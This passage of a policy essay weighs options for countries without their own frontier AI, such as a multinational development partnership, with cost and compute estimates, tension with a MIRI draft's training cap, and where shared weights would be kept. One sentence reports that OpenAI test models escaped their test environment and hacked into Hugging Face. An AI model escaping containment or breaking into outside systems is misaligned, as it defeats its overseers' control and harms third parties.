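Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue in *Access is Not Safety* that even reliable access would leave a country with too little control. The June 2026 suspension cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, among others, but the researchers also worry about how the models behave. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. A country that only uses a model has no influence over how its developer trains and tests it, or how fast the developer proceeds.

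The objection also applies to the MIRI draft. The draft would slow development for everyone, but only the United States and China would initially decide the thresholds, the permitted techniques and any amendments. They could invite other states to join their discussions or, later, their council. The rest could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

States could instead develop a frontier model together. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose this for mid-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers". They argue that these countries now have to choose between depending on American or Chinese models and falling behind by avoiding them. Members would pool chips, researchers and data, and would have guaranteed access to the resulting model. Hatz, who helped write the proposal, and Andersson Lipcsey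 suggest that a few countries could start and others could join later. Sweden, for example, could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others could bring more chips.

Cost is the most obvious difficulty. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. They count over €20 billion in EU commitments to AI computing, about enough for one such cluster. A serious developer also needs chips for experiments and serving users, and would soon have to buy a newer cluster. Belfield estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could require cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. He also proposed a joint project, but one led by the United States.

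Abecassis and colleagues estimated that the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. If those countries had used all of their chips for 90 days, at 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, they could have completed a training run of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used to train GPT-4. But Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 800 times larger, would be possible by 2030. Five planned European data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each would narrow that gap but not close it.

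Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership needn't match American spending. Mistral and DeepSeek came fairly close to the frontier with less money, and a partnership could concentrate on reliability, which hospitals and banks value. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That is weak evidence that these researchers would join, since many may have good jobs at American companies and not want to move.

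Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that Europe has only about a tenth of America's operational AI computing power and that pooling doesn't produce any chips. A partnership would still have to buy most of its chips from American companies, under American export rules. It would also have to train models at sites in several countries, because no single European site can supply enough electricity. Engineers have not yet demonstrated the newest methods for this at the scale of the largest models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also accept that democratic governments would have more freedom than private companies to try to build safer AI, but would not automatically do so.

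A multinational developer would also conflict with the MIRI cap, because it would aim to train a model far above the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A single country could afford a run at that limit, which would take 694,000 chip-hours and cost about $8 million at $12 per chip-hour, so there would be little reason to pool chips below it. The draft would also ban research into distributed training that could help developers avoid monitored facilities, which might cover some of the methods a partnership would need.

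States could reconcile guaranteed access with a training cap by letting one shared project train above the cap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists such a project as an option, with checks to ensure that nobody else is developing frontier AI. Scher and colleagues also include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions. Members of a shared project would have a say in how the next models were made, as well as a right to use them.

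Members would still have to decide where to keep the weights. If every member held a readable copy, no government could cut off the others, but one careless or hostile member could leak the model. If a single site served everyone, the country that hosted it could switch the model off, as the United States did in June 2026.
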